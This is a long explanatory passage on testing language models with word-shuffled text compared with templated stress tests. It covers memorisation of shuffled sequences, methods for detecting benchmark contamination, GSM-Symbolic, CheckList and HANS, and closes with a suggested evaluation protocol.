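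Recognising the source can also lower the loss. A model that recognises this sentence after a few words is in nearly the same position as the predictor with the hat in the section on bits, which knew the words but not their order. The shuffled order of the 22 words, two of which are "were", adds 69 bits to the loss, and remembering the book can't reduce that. For an unfamiliar sentence, the loss also includes uncertainty about which words will occur, and remembering the sentence can remove much of this part. Memorisation affects a restoration test even more, because a model that remembers the sentence can write it out perfectly.

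Now take a question from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, with its words shuffled:

> tissue following of EXCEPT examples the connective are of All

The options for one shuffled question are ligaments, muscle, blood and cartilage. A capable model can work out that the question asks which of these is not connective tissue. If the model memorised the published question and its answer, it can use that memory as well as it could before the shuffle. Shuffling the options too would detect a model that had memorised only the answer's letter, but not one that had memorised "muscle".

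A model could answer correctly here without remembering the exam, because biology textbooks contain the same fact. Where the answer comes from hardly matters for questions that mainly test recall. One example is another MMLU item, which asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) classifies as largely a test of recall. The source matters much more for a maths problem, where a model can remember the answer instead of calculating it.

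There is some evidence that models can recall answers from damaged questions. *LogitTrace* (2025), which proposes a way to detect contamination, describes a model that received only a few keywords from a benchmark question and still gave the right answer with a full explanation. The researchers interpret this as recall of memorised content. That is plausible, but it is a single example, and a few keywords are sometimes enough to work out what a question is asking.

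*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether models could extract the answer from written-out reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a maths competition. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 89.67% right when all the words of the reasoning were in random order, and none when it received no reasoning. The experiment didn't test memorisation, so it bears on this question only indirectly, but it shows that a recent model can usually find the answer in reasoning whose words have been shuffled.

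*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares how well nine models remember existing riddles with how well they solve them. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of each riddle's words and counted how often it completed the riddle almost word for word. Models that completed more riddles also solved more of them (rank correlation 0.88), and the researchers conclude that the models solved these riddles at least partly by retrieval. The correlation alone is weak support for this, because a better model may be better at both remembering and solving riddles.

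### Training models on shuffled sequences

A shuffled sequence that is new today can enter the training data of a later model. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) tested how easily models memorise such sequences. The experiments used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at different stages of training.

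The researchers collected 100 sequences of 256 tokens from news stories, Wikipedia, program code, academic papers and quotations from novels. All the text was newer than Pythia's training data, and no document shared more than 50 characters in a row with that data. They then made a copy of each sequence and randomly shuffled its tokens.

They continued normal training from a checkpoint but inserted some of these sequences, each appearing once every 50,000 or every 10,000 training examples. A control model had the same training without the insertions. To measure memorisation, they prompted the trained model with pieces of a sequence, 8 to 64 tokens long, and counted how many of the following tokens it reproduced exactly, taking the longest match as the score.

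On average, the models reproduced longer stretches of the original sequences than of the shuffled ones. The exception, at both insertion rates, was the model with 2.8 billion parameters when training resumed from its checkpoint at 10,000 steps. Huang and colleagues don't explain this result. More frequent repetition narrowed the gap between original and shuffled sequences, especially for a model with 160 million parameters.

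A single exposure had little effect. At most, a model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced about 12 tokens of an original sequence in the setting closest to normal training, and about 5 tokens of a shuffled one.

Perplexity started higher on the shuffled sequences, and it fell faster on those that the models memorised than on the originals. A perfectly memorised sequence has a perplexity close to 1 in any order, so a sequence that starts higher has further to fall. The faster fall therefore doesn't mean that shuffled text is easier to memorise.

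The most likely reason for the difference in memorisation is that a model doesn't have to store all of a normal sequence. The control model, which had never trained on the inserted sequences, correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other model had memorised. A model can guess far fewer tokens in a shuffled sequence, so it has to store more of the sequence. If all 256 tokens were different, their random order alone would take 1,684 bits to store.

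Huang and colleagues also considered the opposite hypothesis, that shuffled text is easier to memorise because its unusual combinations of tokens act as labels. Their results count against this as the main mechanism. But in sequences without a clear structure, the memorised tokens depended more on the relatively rare tokens in the prompt. This gives modest support to the worry about "Dursley" and "Privet", although the researchers didn't test whether a shuffled passage can trigger recall of its original.

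Later Pythia checkpoints memorised longer stretches of both kinds of text, and the larger Pythia model memorised more than the smaller one after fewer repetitions. Current models are much larger and better trained than the Pythia models, which date from 2023, so they probably memorise shuffled text more easily.

### After a shuffled set is published

If a tester publishes a fixed shuffled set and a later model trains on it, the set becomes ordinary contaminated data. The random order makes it harder to memorise, but copies on several websites would repeat it enough for a model to memorise it.

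A tester can use the loss to detect whether a model has memorised published shuffled sentences. Specifying the order of 20 different shuffled words takes 61 bits, so a model that hasn't seen the order can't average a loss below 61 bits per sentence. If a model averages 40 bits on the published sentences, it has almost certainly trained on them. The tester can confirm this by shuffling the same sentences again, which should raise the loss back above 61 bits.

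If the test set was published with an answer key, a model can learn which answer goes with which collection of words, and reshuffling the words doesn't remove that association. To avoid this, the tester has to replace the source text or keep the answers private.

Shuffled copies can also help a model memorise the original text. Shilov and colleagues inserted 100-token passages into books and continued training several small models on the books. Each passage appeared once exactly and nine times in altered form. The researchers then measured how well each model's loss separated these passages from similar ones it hadn't trained on, and worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect. On their scale, an altered copy scores 1 if it contributes as much as an exact copy and 0 if it contributes nothing.

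One kind of altered copy contained the passage's tokens in shuffled blocks of two, five or ten. Memorisation was very sensitive to order. When only 10% of all token pairs had switched order, the score fell to about 0.53. But heavier shuffling didn't reduce it to zero. With ten-token blocks and half of all pairs switched, which is the average for a uniform shuffle, the score was 0.44.

Most of that 0.44 came from the blocks themselves. When the researchers scattered the same ten-token blocks separately through the training data, the score was still 0.31. They never shuffled single tokens, so a full word shuffle may contribute much less. The shuffling tests used only one model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, which is even older than the Pythia models.

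Still, Shilov and colleagues point to a gap in how developers clean their training data. Searching that data for eight-word runs from a benchmark won't find a fully shuffled copy, so the copy stays in. The best precaution is to publish the shuffling code and let each tester draw new seeds. If the shuffled text must be public, it should carry a unique marker string that developers can search for, like the one in BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests.

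### Using recent text

For Scrambled Bench, Cao and colleagues used news questions from the months just before their tests rather than relying on scrambling to avoid memorised content. They worried that a model might have memorised the original sentences, which would make its high restoration scores meaningless. One question is who won the 2023 Masters, and a model that had memorised Jon Rahm's win could answer it without using the scrambled passage.

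The researchers were less strict with their other material. The scrambled maths problems came from a 2017 dataset and the scrambled dialogues from a 2019 one, so GPT-4 may have seen both in training. It solved only about two thirds of the unscrambled maths problems, which suggests that it hadn't memorised most of the answers.

Recent text also matters when the tester measures loss, even though the shuffled copy is always new. In the invented example from the section on bits, shuffling raised a model's loss from 100 bits per sentence to 150, too small a rise to prove that the model had adapted badly. If the model had memorised the originals, it might average only 10 bits on them. The rise would then be 140 bits, far more than the bits needed to encode the random order, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model handles shuffled text badly.

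It is hard to be sure that text is recent. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much similar models disagree about the next token. To reduce overlap with the models' training data, they used pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected in August 2026. They kept only pages containing a date from June to August, cleaned the text, and took no more than one document from each group of related websites. They used web text from 2019 for comparison.

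Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the date on a page may not be its true publication date, and that new pages can contain old quotations and boilerplate. A page from August 2026 might well quote the first sentence of *Harry Potter*. They also caution that a difference between the 2019 and 2026 results wouldn't isolate the effect of memorisation, because the two collections may differ in other ways.

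Recent text protects against memorised content better than shuffling does. If neither the passage nor its facts were in the training data, the model has no wording, source or answer to remember. This protection lasts only until a later model trains on the same pages. Testers can always make new shuffles or regenerate items from a template, but a new shuffle does little about remembered answers. A tester who wants out-of-distribution text without memorised content should therefore shuffle recent text, since neither measure is enough alone.

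### Reordering to detect contamination

Shuffling can also be used to test for contamination. The tester keeps the wording of every item and changes only the order of the items in the file, or of the answer options in a question. If the model gives the published order a much higher probability than the other orders, it was probably trained on the published version.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) turned this idea into a statistical test. The test requires the items to be exchangeable, so that a model that has never seen the file would not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

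The simplest version compares the published order with many random orders of the whole file. This is slow, because the model has to process the entire file for each order, and 99 random orders can't give a p-value below 0.01. Oren and colleagues therefore cut the file into sections, usually 50, and shuffle the items within each one. For section $i$, they calculate

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{random orders})$$

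A t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is above zero. A model can fail even if its preference for the published order is small, as long as it is consistent.

To validate the test, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten benchmark test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

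They also tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The strongest evidence was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on one set of science questions, which is borderline given how many tests they ran.

A negative result doesn't rule out contamination. Oren and colleagues point out that their test detects only training on the benchmark file itself, so it misses a model that learned the answers from the sources used to write the questions. A positive result can also be wrong if the published order wasn't random. They suspect that this is the case for at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files.

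Uniformly shuffled text meets the requirement because every order of the words was equally likely. A tester can therefore compare the published order of each sentence with new shuffles of the same words. If the model consistently assigns higher probability to the published orders, that is strong evidence that it trained on them.

Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, test multiple-choice questions for leakage one at a time by reordering the answer options. Four options have 24 possible orders, and the method flags a question as leaked if the model gives the published order the highest probability.

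The method was tested on 1,000 MMLU questions after Llama 2 7B had been trained on half of them. It correctly classified 71% of the questions as seen or unseen in training after one pass through the training questions, and 90.9% after ten. Without the assumption that the model had trained on the published order, accuracy fell to about chance after one pass and to 80% after ten.

The method also raises many false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that after one pass it flagged about 20% of the questions that weren't in the extra training. If each order were equally likely to get the highest probability from the model, the method would flag only 1 in 24, or about 4%. Some of the questions may have been in Llama 2's original training data. Others may have options in a natural order, such as numbers from smallest to largest, which a model would rate as more likely even if it hadn't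 been trained on the question. Ni and colleagues ranked 35 open models by the share of questions flagged, and both problems could affect that ranking.

Choosing the source text carefully is still safer than trying to detect contamination afterwards, given these limits and the mostly inconclusive results that Boglioni and colleagues got in 2025.

### A protocol

These steps extend the recipe in the section on building test sets:

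1. Check that the source text is private or recent for every model in the comparison. Search the web for a few long phrases from each recent passage, and drop any passage that turns up on older pages.
2. Make a second version of each passage with new names for people, places and organisations. Change them in the question and the answer options too, and choose names that are about as common and split into about as many tokens.
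3. Shuffle both versions with the same seed, and keep both unshuffled copies. Draw new seeds for each evaluation, and don't publish the shuffled text.
4. For some questions, change a detail so that the correct answer changes.
5. Show the model each shuffled passage and ask where it comes from. Report results with and without the passages that it identifies.
6. Put the items in random order before sharing the set with anyone, and say so in the documentation. This makes it possible to run the test by Oren and colleagues later.

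Step 4 follows the reasoning in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026). A model that has memorised an answer will tend to repeat it after the change, while a model that works the problem out should give the new answer. Step 4 is worth the extra effort because it is the only step that directly tests for remembered answers. The change has to remain detectable after shuffling. Replacing "five apples" with "seven apples" works, but swapping two names doesn't, because the shuffled passage would contain the same words as before.

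The versions from steps 2 and 3 give four scores. Suppose a model gets these (invented) results on a set of older passages:

| | Normal order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 90% | 75% |
| New names | 88% | 60% |

Replacing the names with new ones lowers accuracy by 2 points when the text is in normal order and by 15 points when it is shuffled. Apparently the model could read the normal text whatever the names were but relied on familiar names when the words were shuffled, which would be consistent with the model having recognised the source.

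Another explanation is that familiar names make shuffled text easier to piece together, even when the model has never seen the passage. The tester can check this by making the same four versions of recent passages. If replacing the names also lowers the score by 15 points on those passages, the drop can be explained without assuming that the model recognised the source.

A small drop in performance after shuffling doesn't rule out memorisation. Huang and colleagues found that a Pythia model could sometimes continue a memorised passage after they replaced a name in the prompt with another of the same kind.

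## Shuffled sets compared with templated stress tests

A shuffled set can show that a model depends on word order, but it rarely shows which ability fails without it. Templated stress tests target one ability at a time, though their designers have to decide in advance what to test and how to word it.

### How a template works

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for writing such tests. One of its templates tests whether a model that judges the tone of a text can handle negation:

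> I {NEGATION} {POSITIVE VERB} the {THING}.

| Slot | Some of the fillers |
|---|---|
| NEGATION | didn't, can't say I |
| POSITIVE VERB | love, like |
| THING | food, flight, service |

The program combines the fillers in every possible way. These lists give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, including "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the service". All 12 are negative, so nobody has to label them one by one. In 2019, Google's commercial tone classifier misclassified 76.4% of the sentences made from longer lists.

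CheckList calls this a minimum functionality test, a set of simple items with known answers. Its invariance tests make a change that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, replacing one place name with another in tweets about airlines changed the Google classifier's answer 20.8% of the time. In a directional expectation test, the change should move the answer one way or not at all. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should never make its tone more positive, but the classifier scored the tweet as more positive in 34.6% of cases.

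A word shuffle that keeps the original labels is an invariance test. The test is fair only if shuffling the words leaves the right answer unchanged, which is often doubtful.

### Earlier stress tests

The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) credits *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) with introducing the term "stress test" for tasks where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In the 2018 paper, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues sorted a sample of a leading model's mistakes by cause, then wrote rules to produce many more items of each kind. Most of the rules alter existing sentences instead of filling slots in a template.

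The competence tests cover opposites and numbers, the distraction tests add irrelevant words, and the noise test adds spelling errors. One distraction test adds "and true is true" to the second sentence, which doesn't affect the logic. This addition lowered the leading model's accuracy from 74.2% to 47.2%. When a word was replaced with its opposite, accuracy was 15.1%, well below the 33% expected from guessing.

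McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used filled templates to test for a particular shortcut. Among MNLI training pairs whose second sentence used only words from the first, they found 2,158 in which the second sentence followed from the first and only 261 in which it didn't. A model could therefore do well by answering "follows" whenever the words overlap.

The HANS test set has 30 templates with 1,000 items each. The shortcut gives the right answer for half the templates and the wrong one for the rest. One template turns "The lawyer by the actor ran" into "The actor ran", which doesn't follow. BERT almost always answered "follows", and it scored 0% on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

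That last pair is a reordering with a known answer. McCoy and colleagues also chose words that let either person plausibly do the action, so general knowledge doesn't help. A random shuffle of a news sentence guarantees neither property.

### Maths questions with new names and numbers

In one example question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. If the Friday and Saturday numbers become *x* and *y*, the total is always 3*x* + *y*, and a program can produce any number of versions.

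In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each. Every template includes conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a number of people to be whole. They checked that each template gave the original answer when filled with the original values, then read ten versions of each by hand. They reviewed a version again if fewer than two models solved it.

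Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 21 of them did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. The researchers suggest that some models had trained on the original questions, and hypothesise that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

They also report that accuracy varied a lot between sets of 100 new versions. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst of the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart. Chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart.

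Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models. They treated the 50 versions of each question as related, since a hard question tends to be hard in every version. On this analysis, only eight models showed a statistically significant drop. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the drop remained significant for four of the eight. The other drops may still be real, because 100 original questions is a small sample. But the evidence for a general failure of reasoning is much weaker than it first seemed.

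Mirzadeh and colleagues saw the largest effect when they added irrelevant remarks to the questions. Adding that five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average" leaves the answer to the kiwi question at 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185. Such remarks lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original remarks were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. With all 945 usable remarks, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. However, GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them clearly irrelevant. On those 117, accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance.

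A model chose the 117 and may have picked the remarks that models most easily ignore. The rerun is still good evidence that many such remarks make the right answer debatable. For example, the writer of a question that mentions last month's price might intend the reader to use it.

Strong models also score so high on these templates that there is little room left to tell them apart. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) reports scores of around 90% on GSM-Symbolic for DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o.

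### When the wording decides the result

A model's score on a template can depend as much on the template's wording as on the ability it is meant to test. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates*, MacPhail, Harbecke and colleagues (2024) tested two models that detect reports of drug side effects in social media posts. On held-out posts, the models had almost identical F1 scores, 0.698 and 0.700. F1 accounts for both missed reports and false alarms.

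The researchers then wrote 99 templates and used them to produce 11,265 test sentences. Some tested whether a model accounts for the fact that a side effect must come after the drug. When words like "before" and "after" gave the order, as in "Before having acid reflux, I was put on zoloft", one model recognised 48% of the side effects and the other 25%. When a single time expression gave the order, as in "3 months ago" for the drug and "now" for the symptom, they recognised 90% and 80%.

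A tester who had written only the second kind of sentence would have concluded that both models understood the order of events. Długosz and colleagues found a similar result with maths: five of the eight models with a significant drop showed no significant drop under any of four other prompt formats.

Newer models are also sensitive to wording. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) rewrote MMLU questions and tested 23 models, including GPT-5 mini. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, while rearranging the grammar lowered it by 1.64. The synonym figure probably overstates the problem, because some replacements damaged technical terms, such as Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs", which became "Ladder of necessities".

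Judging by the smaller figure, moving phrases around hardly affects these models' performance when the sentence stays grammatical. A large drop after a random shuffle is therefore probably due to the lost grammar rather than to words being in unusual positions.

### 8,000 sentences and 2^61 orders

A template with three slots and 20 fillers for each gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 sentences, so picking one takes about 13 bits. Picking one order of 20 different words takes 61 bits, as calculated earlier, so there are about 2^61 orders. That is about 300 trillion times the number of sentences the template gives.

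But all 2^61 orders contain the same 20 words about the same subject, so shuffling a sentence about a bank merger won't show how the model handles football or medicine. The 61 bits are random noise from the shuffling program, whereas the template's 13 bits change what the sentence is about. The tester can also see whether the model fails mostly on templated sentences with "can't say I".

The 8,000 sentences aren't 8,000 independent pieces of evidence either, because they all share one pattern. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how little repetition adds. With $m$ sources, $k$ versions of each, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results for two versions of the same source, the test is worth as much as

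$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent items. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5. Then 100 sentences in 50 orders each give 5,000 test items but are worth only 196 independent ones. With 1,000 orders each they are worth 200, and no number of extra orders can raise that further. Shuffling 500 different sentences once each would be worth 500, with a tenth of the work for the model.

The same formula applies to GSM-Symbolic's 100 templates with 50 versions each. For either design, the number of sources (texts or templates) is a better measure of how varied the evidence is than the number of test items.

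### What a failure tells you

Templated tests are clearly better than shuffled sets for finding the cause of a failure. If a model labels both "I like the service" and "I can't say I like the service" positive, the problem is almost certainly negation. A wrong answer on a shuffled review could mean that the model relied on word order, that it had never adapted to shuffled text, or that shuffling destroyed the review's meaning.

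Shuffling has an advantage over templates when testers don't know which weaknesses to look for. A template tests only the weaknesses its author thought of, while a word shuffle removes every word-order clue at once. If the score barely changes, the tester learns that the task doesn't need word order, without having to guess how the model might have used it. Block and window shuffles can narrow down the cause of a drop in score, though not as far as a pair of template sentences can.

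A model can also pass a templated test by learning to ignore one phrase rather than irrelevant remarks in general. Naik and colleagues trained a network on items containing the phrase "and false is not true". It then scored 68.9% on new items with that phrase, but only 49.0% when the phrase was "green is not red".

### Whether the right answer is known

A template's author can work out the answer from the fillers, as when the template asks for 3*x* + *y*. People often have to check the labels on shuffled items, but a loss test on shuffled text needs no labels because the correct next token is the one that comes next in the text.

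The known answer in a template is reliable only if the author's rule is. When three people checked a sample of Naik and colleagues' opposites, at least two agreed with the intended label on only 86% of items. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for testing GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash without labels, by comparing each answer with the answer to an altered question. Under its negation rule, the answer should reverse. But the paper's example changes "common" to "not uncommon", which means roughly the same thing, so a model that understood the question would give the same answer and fail.

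Mistakes like this are easier to fix in a template than in a shuffled set, because correcting the template's rule fixes every sentence made from it, while a person has to reread each doubtful shuffled item.

### Natural text, topics and vocabulary

Shuffled sets start from real text that people wrote, with its names, slang and rare words. Template sentences can be stiff, as in MacPhail and colleagues' example "After taking cymbalta, I had weight gain", where a person would write "I gained weight". But a template sentence is usually much closer to real language than a shuffled one like "cat the on mat sat the", which nobody would write. Text with scrambled letters is a little closer to what people write, since it resembles typos.

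Templates can also give too much weight to rare situations. When MacPhail and colleagues read 1,000 posts from their data, only eight expressed the order of events, and only one contained a negation of the kind they were testing. A weakness revealed by those templates would therefore affect few posts. It still deserves attention in medicine, because a rare mistake about a side effect can matter more than many common ones.

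Real text has a much more varied vocabulary than templated text, because template authors have to write or collect the words that fill the gaps. *LPDS* (2026), which reuses the GSM-Symbolic templates, extended their lists of names and objects by hand for more variety. CheckList speeds this up by having RoBERTa suggest words for a gap, as in "I really ___ the flight", and a person then sorts the suggestions.

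However, a test with a wide vocabulary may not cover many abilities. A thousand shuffled news sentences might include only a few where word order alone shows who did what to whom. HANS has thousands of such items, all about a small cast of judges, lawyers and actors.

### Cost and other languages

Shuffling takes less work at first. Anyone can shuffle a million sentences in a few seconds, while templates take planning, writing and checking. For GSM-Symbolic, the manual check alone covered 1,000 questions. If people have to relabel the shuffled items, though, the work grows with every new text, whereas a finished template produces new labelled items with almost no extra work. In a user study, CheckList's software also helped people write about twice as many tests and find almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

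The difference is greater in other languages. English templates mostly work by dropping words into slots, but French adjectives change with the subject's gender, as in "Julien est grand" and "Juliette est grande". Hlavnova and Ruder (2023), in *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features*, built a template system for 12 languages that tracks gender, number and case. Existing software could generate word forms, but its accuracy ranged from over 90% in many languages to 23% in Arabic, so they listed the forms for their tests by hand.

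A shuffling program needs little change for most languages, except those written without spaces between words. Its results are harder to compare across languages, because the same word shuffle can do more damage to English than to Latin. Templates take a lot of work to translate but can test the same ability in each language. Hlavnova and Ruder used them this way and also found problems that an English test would miss, such as telling the time in Swahili, where hours are counted from sunrise.

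### Exposure to memorised content

Templated tests are a stronger defence than shuffled ones against a model that has memorised a published test. Shuffling blocks recall of the exact wording, but the model may still identify the source or reproduce the memorised answer. A template with new numbers also changes the answer, so a model that reproduces the old answer gets the new version wrong.

Templated stress tests are weaker when the model has trained on the templates. The GSM-Symbolic generator is now part of Reasoning Gym, a library of generated tasks, so a developer can train a model on unlimited versions of the same 100 questions. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses the Reasoning Gym version as one of its tasks. A model trained this way won't have seen the exact numbers in the test, but the questions will no longer be out of distribution in any useful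 sense.

A shuffled set made from this month's news doesn't have that problem, even if the shuffling code is public. Researchers can keep their templates private, but then others can't check the wording.

### Grading both designs by severity

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) presents a framework that makes different kinds of change to a question easier to compare. It starts from the same 100 questions as GSM-Symbolic and applies seven kinds of change, mostly at five levels of severity. A language model wrote 5,673 altered questions, and 4,473 passed automatic checks, including one that the meaning had stayed the same.

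For five of the seven kinds, severity is the share of the text that changed:

$$\text{severity} = 1 - \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the combined length of the two versions. The framework grades each question by the severity it actually reached, not the one requested. It then reports a model's "collapse point", the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's score on the clean questions.

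| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and other noise | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Extra background | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |

Phi-4-mini failed on text with damaged spelling but handled irrelevant sentences, while GPT-4o mini did the reverse. Testing only one kind of change would therefore have given the wrong idea of how these models handle the other.

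Across all seven kinds of change, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98% on clean questions to 65% at level 5. These overall results are harder to interpret because the levels for unanswerable questions are different types of question rather than degrees of severity. Level 5 contains the type that is hardest for models, questions with an impossible premise, so much of the final drop isn't caused by greater severity.

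Grading by measured change would work well for shuffled sets. A tester could compare a shuffle and a template edit that change the text by similar amounts, without assuming that they change the meaning equally. For example, swapping "judge" and "lawyer" changes few characters but reverses the meaning.

### Both designs on the same models

The closest existing comparisons use small spelling changes rather than full shuffles. Ribeiro and colleagues tested five sentiment classifiers on both templates and tweets with two neighbouring letters swapped. The swap changed between 3.8% and 10.4% of the answers. On template sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", four of the five classifiers failed at least 84.8% of the time, and RoBERTa failed 7.2% of the time. A classifier that did well on the letter test could therefore still fail on negation. The two tests aren't equally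 severe, though, because swapping two letters changes a tweet very little.

Naik and colleagues tested six models on spelling errors and other stress tests. In their published scores, the models rank in almost the same order on spelling errors as on the "and true is true" test (rank correlation 0.94), but the order on spelling errors has little relation to the order on the opposites test (−0.20). Six models are too few for precise correlations, but the results suggest that letter damage can stand in for some stress tests and not for others.

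One of the six models is a bag-of-words network, so it would score perfectly on any invariance test that shuffles words. It scored 6.3% on opposites, the worst of the six.

An experiment by Al-Negheimish and colleagues connects shuffled sets and templated stress tests more directly. Training BERT with shuffled sentences improved its results on items like those in HANS, although BERT is an old model.

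A proper comparison would use the same content for both designs:

| | Normal order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Recent real sentences | A | B |
| Template sentences | C | D |

The tester would write questions about each sentence, such as who called whom, and have people mark which can still be answered after shuffling. Comparing A with B shows the effect of shuffling real text, and comparing C with D shows whether the effect is the same for template sentences. Without D, the tester couldn't tell whether a gap between the designs came from the shuffling or from the template's narrow vocabulary.

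The same models would also need a score on a practical task, such as answering real customers' messages from a company whose data they never trained on. With at least 30 models from several developers, the tester could check whether the shuffled score predicts the practical score better than the normal score (A) alone, and whether adding the template score (C) improves the prediction. Models from the same family tend to be similar, so the tester should check that the prediction also holds for families left out of the calculation.

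If the shuffled score added nothing, shuffled sets would still be useful for studying how models process language, but there would be little reason to use them to choose a model.

### Choosing and combining them

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Does this task need word order? | Word shuffle of real items, with labels checked by people |
| Can the model adapt its predictions to text without normal order? | Loss on shuffled documents, compared with a counting baseline |
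| Can the model read badly damaged spelling? | Letter scramble, with random letters as a control |
| Does the model understand negation, or who did what to whom? | Templates with several wordings for each ability |
| Is the model repeating a memorised answer? | Templates that change the answer, or recent text |
| How well will the model handle our customers' messages? | A sample of those messages |

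Shuffling is a sensible first test when the question is still vague, because it takes little work. If a word shuffle lowers accuracy by 30 points, the tester can read the failures, guess which abilities are involved, and write templates to test each guess. Naik and colleagues began similarly, by reading a model's mistakes before writing any rules.

Each ability needs at least three or four differently worded templates, with results reported separately for each. If the model passes one and fails another, we can conclude only that it handles the first wording, not that it has or lacks the ability. Fillers from recent real text make the vocabulary more varied.

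Templates can also improve a shuffled test. A templated sentence like "The judge called the lawyer" has a known meaning, and it is just as plausible with the two nouns swapped. Once it is shuffled, its words don't show who called whom, so a model should do no better than chance on that question. If the model does better, the shuffle or the word lists left a clue, which the tester should find before trusting the results on real text.
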